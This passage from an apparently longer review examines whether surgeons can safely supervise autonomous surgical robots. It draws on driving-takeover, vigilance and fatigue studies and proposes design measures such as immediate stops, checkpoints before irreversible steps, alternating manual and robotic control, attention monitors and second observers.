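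The simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the participant typed a text message with their head outside the viewer. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios and stayed on the sidewalk in the other two, where the alarm was false. One scenario of each kind also included an oncoming car.

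Participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their first steering or pedal movement when they avoided a collision and 2.8 seconds when they didn't, which was almost all of the three seconds they had. Takeover speed had no clear link with collisions. Participants who could answer more questions about the scene tended to have fewer collisions, but this link was statistically significant in only two of the four scenarios and not overall (*p* = 0.078).

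Levendovics and colleagues conclude that understanding the situation matters more than reacting quickly. That is plausible, but the participants answered the questions after each drive, and a crash may have affected what they remembered. The reaction times also varied too little to show much about the value of speed. Everyone was texting instead of watching, so the experiment did not test people who had watched for a long time.

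The false alarms may be more relevant to surgery. Collisions were most common when the alarm was false and another car was coming, so taking over needlessly could cause a crash. A surgeon who grabs the controls after a false alarm might likewise tear tissue that the robot was holding safely.

Drivers can be much slower to take over when nothing is urgent. Levendovics and colleagues cite a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for planned takeovers, depending partly on what else the driver was doing. An average of under three seconds would therefore be a poor basis for designing a robot, because the slowest surgeon may take several times as long.

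On longer drives, watching a car drive itself quickly becomes tiring. After 50 minutes of automated driving in the study by Coyne and colleagues, 80 percent of participants had shown signs of sleepiness and almost half had needed effort to stay awake. Their sleepiness doesn't show that they would have taken over more slowly, but in the experiment by Saxby and others described at the start, passive fatigue did slow drivers' braking and steering in an emergency.

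More automation also seems to make failures harder to handle. Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment by Strand and others in which more drivers failed to respond to a fault when the car controlled both speed and steering than when it controlled only speed. In another experiment, by De Waard and others, about half the participants did not respond properly in an emergency. Endsley and Kiris found that people were slower just after an automation failure than when they had been in manual control all along, but the slowdown was smaller when the system had been only partly automated.

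*Physiological Markers of Vigilance Variation in a Supervisory Task* (Maille, Salomone and colleagues, 2022) provides similar evidence from flight. Nine volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for 48 minutes and responded to 16 alarms. Their eyes were closed for more of the time as the session went on, and they reported more fatigue afterwards. The researchers had no good measure of the volunteers' performance, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became worse supervisors.

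### What applies to surgeons

Surgeons have far more training than the volunteers in most of these experiments, and an expert may recognize trouble from a small change in the color or tension of tissue. This training should help surgeons understand what has gone wrong after they take over from the robot, but it may not help them keep watching, since trained radar operators also missed signals. Driving experience made no clear difference in the da Vinci console experiment, though 15 people are too few to rule out a benefit.

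A supervising surgeon also loses information. Cabrall and colleagues cite Wickens and Kessel, who attributed the advantage of people in manual control partly to the forces they feel as they act and correct. A surgeon who pulls on tissue can feel or see it give way under their own movement. When a robot pulls, the surgeon has only the picture and may not know how much force the robot was set to apply.

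Several conditions favor surgery over driving. The operating room has other people in it, whereas a driver may be alone. Autonomous phases may last only minutes, with manual work before and after. Stopping is also usually safer in surgery, because an instrument that holds still will often do no harm, while a car that stops on a highway may be hit from behind.

Keeping autonomous phases short does not solve every attention problem. The texting drivers knew little about the road after looking away for less than a minute. A surgeon who uses a three-minute phase to answer a question about the next patient could similarly lose track of the operation. A surgeon who has been on call overnight may start with weaker situation awareness, and a phase in the third hour could add passive fatigue to the fatigue from earlier work.

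The most important difference is that the drivers had an alarm, and their takeover times began when it sounded. If a robot starts to cut the wrong tube and its software detects nothing wrong, the surgeon has to notice the error before taking over. Loeb's anesthesia residents took about a minute on average to notice a silent abnormal reading. A surgeon watching a close-up video should see a wrong movement much sooner, but no experiment has shown how much sooner.

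### How far does the instrument travel?

In a hypothetical example, an instrument moves toward a vein at 5 millimeters per second, and an alarm sounds as soon as it leaves its intended path. The instrument travels another 10 millimeters if the surgeon takes over in 2 seconds, and 35 millimeters if the surgeon needs 7 seconds. The distance is the speed multiplied by the time until the instrument stops.

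The table also includes an automatic stop that takes a tenth of a second. Its last column gives the fastest the instrument could move and still stop within 2 millimeters, a margin chosen for illustration.

| Time until the instrument stops | Distance at 5 mm per second | Highest speed for a 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds (automatic stop) | 0.5 mm | 20 mm per second |
| 2 seconds | 10 mm | 1 mm per second |
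| 7 seconds | 35 mm | 0.3 mm per second |

Without an alarm, the surgeon also needs time to notice the error. Taking five seconds to notice it would increase the robot's travel from 10 millimeters to 35, or from 35 to 60. The robot in the rabbit experiments had a speed limit of 50 millimeters per second, ten times the speed in the example. It would seldom move that fast in a straight line toward something it could damage, but if it did, it would travel 100 millimeters during even a 2-second takeover.

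Surgeons can't react fast enough to protect a structure a few millimeters from the robot's instrument unless the robot moves very slowly. They can prevent errors that develop over many seconds, such as working toward the wrong duct. Stopping the robot is quicker than taking over, because the surgeon can press a pedal before working out what to do next. A robot should therefore let the surgeon stop it without taking control at the same time.

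### Checkpoints and shared work

One remedy is for the robot to stop before any irreversible step, such as cutting a duct, and wait for the surgeon's approval. Yee and colleagues similarly had the surgeon select each phase. The pauses in which people loaded clips for SRT-H could serve the same purpose. During each stop, the surgeon can look for as long as they need, so the distances in the table don't matter then.

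Surgeons may approve proposals without looking, because pressing "yes" becomes a habit after 200 correct ones. The robot could instead have the surgeon mark the duct on the screen before it displays its own choice, and stop if the two differ. This takes a few more seconds but requires the surgeon to look at the anatomy. Checkpoints cannot catch an instrument that slips between them, and nobody has tested how checkpoints affect surgeons' vigilance.

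Better evidence supports alternating manual and autonomous steps. Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people monitored an automated system better after a period of manual control. Scallen, Hancock and Duley tested switching between manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt other tasks. In an operation, control could switch at more natural points, with the robot closing one layer of tissue and the surgeon the next.

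The robot should return control to the surgeon at predictable times. In a driving simulator study by Merat and others, drivers controlled the car better when it returned control on a fixed schedule than when it did so because they had looked away from the road. Regular manual steps would also give surgeons practice, which matters if they can lose skill as endoscopists may after using AI.

A more radical solution is to avoid the supervising role. After studying drivers in a partly automated car, Banks and others suggested that people should either drive or have no part in control. Fewer than about 5 percent of the studies that Cabrall and colleagues surveyed recommended avoiding the role. Robots cannot yet replace surgeons in soft-tissue operations, but surgeons can keep a hand on the tool instead of only supervising. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the Mako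 robot's cutter, and attribute the arrangement mostly to regulatory approval. The evidence on passive fatigue is another reason for the surgeon to keep holding it.

### Warnings and attention monitors

When a robot detects a problem, an urgent warning works better than a mild one. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, had drivers take part in a virtual meeting while a simulated car drove itself. The drivers responded significantly faster to an emergency-style warning than to one that presented taking control as planned. A surgeon already watching the screen may gain less from an urgent warning than a driver in a meeting does. Frequent emergency sounds could also lead to alert fatigue.

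Car makers often start with a mild warning and make it stronger. Cabrall and colleagues timed the sequence in a Tesla from around 2017. Beeps began 15 seconds after the first message, and the car started to slow down after 30 seconds. An instrument moving at 5 millimeters per second would travel 150 millimeters in those 30 seconds. A surgical robot should therefore stop immediately and sound the warning as it stops.

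Attention monitors are designed to act before anything goes wrong. The da Vinci console already has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer, so a robot could pause whenever the surgeon looks up. This would prevent lapses like those of the texting drivers, but it would not detect a surgeon who is looking at the image and thinking about something else.

Eye closure and heart rate might reveal more. Maille and colleagues also gave eight people a 30-minute version of the psychomotor vigilance test. Eye closure and heart rate variability increased during the test, but reaction times did not slow significantly. A monitor using these measures might therefore detect declining vigilance early, or it might flag people who are still performing well. In the autopilot task, heart rate variability also rose when alarms became more frequent and fell when they became rarer, so it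 reflected more than time on task. Like other fatigue detectors, such a monitor could raise many false alerts. It would be reasonable for an alert to trigger a brief pause, but not to force the surgeon to take control.

### A second observer, or a robot that stops itself

A second observer helps most when the two people miss different things. Suppose each misses 30 percent of faults. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 9 percent. But if one fault in ten were hidden from the camera, so that neither could see it, and their other misses were independent, together they would miss about 14 percent, even though each still missed 30 percent overall.

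An assistant at the patient's side can see the instruments outside the body, and so may add more than another person watching the same screen. The observer also needs a stop button and permission to use it without asking. Two people may each relax because the other is watching, so it would be better to give them different things to look for. The anesthesiologist is a poor choice for this job, because trouble with the robot may coincide with trouble in the patient's circulation.

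The quickest protection is a robot that stops by itself. In automated driving, a Level 3 car needs the driver to take over when it can't handle a situation, whereas a Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state before the driver takes control. A surgical robot equivalent to a Level 4 car would stop moving, turn off any cutting current and keep its hold on the tissue until the surgeon was ready.

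How a robot can stop safely depends on the step of the operation. Opening a gripper could release a bleeding vessel, and holding a needle rigidly could tear tissue as the patient breathes. Designers would need to define a safe stop for each task, and surgeons would need to practice taking over from it.

The robot also has to detect that something is wrong. In tests, SRT-H's planner correctly judged whether a correction was necessary 95 percent of the time, but chose the right correction only 70 percent of the time, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. In Seoul, the phase-recognition software failed when the camera changed. If smoke or blood causes errors in the software that moves the instruments, it may also cause errors in software that checks them through the same camera. Limits on speed and force don't depend on the camera, so they would still work when the image is bad. But they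 could not stop a robot from slowly and gently cutting the wrong duct, so the surgeon would still need to check before the cut.
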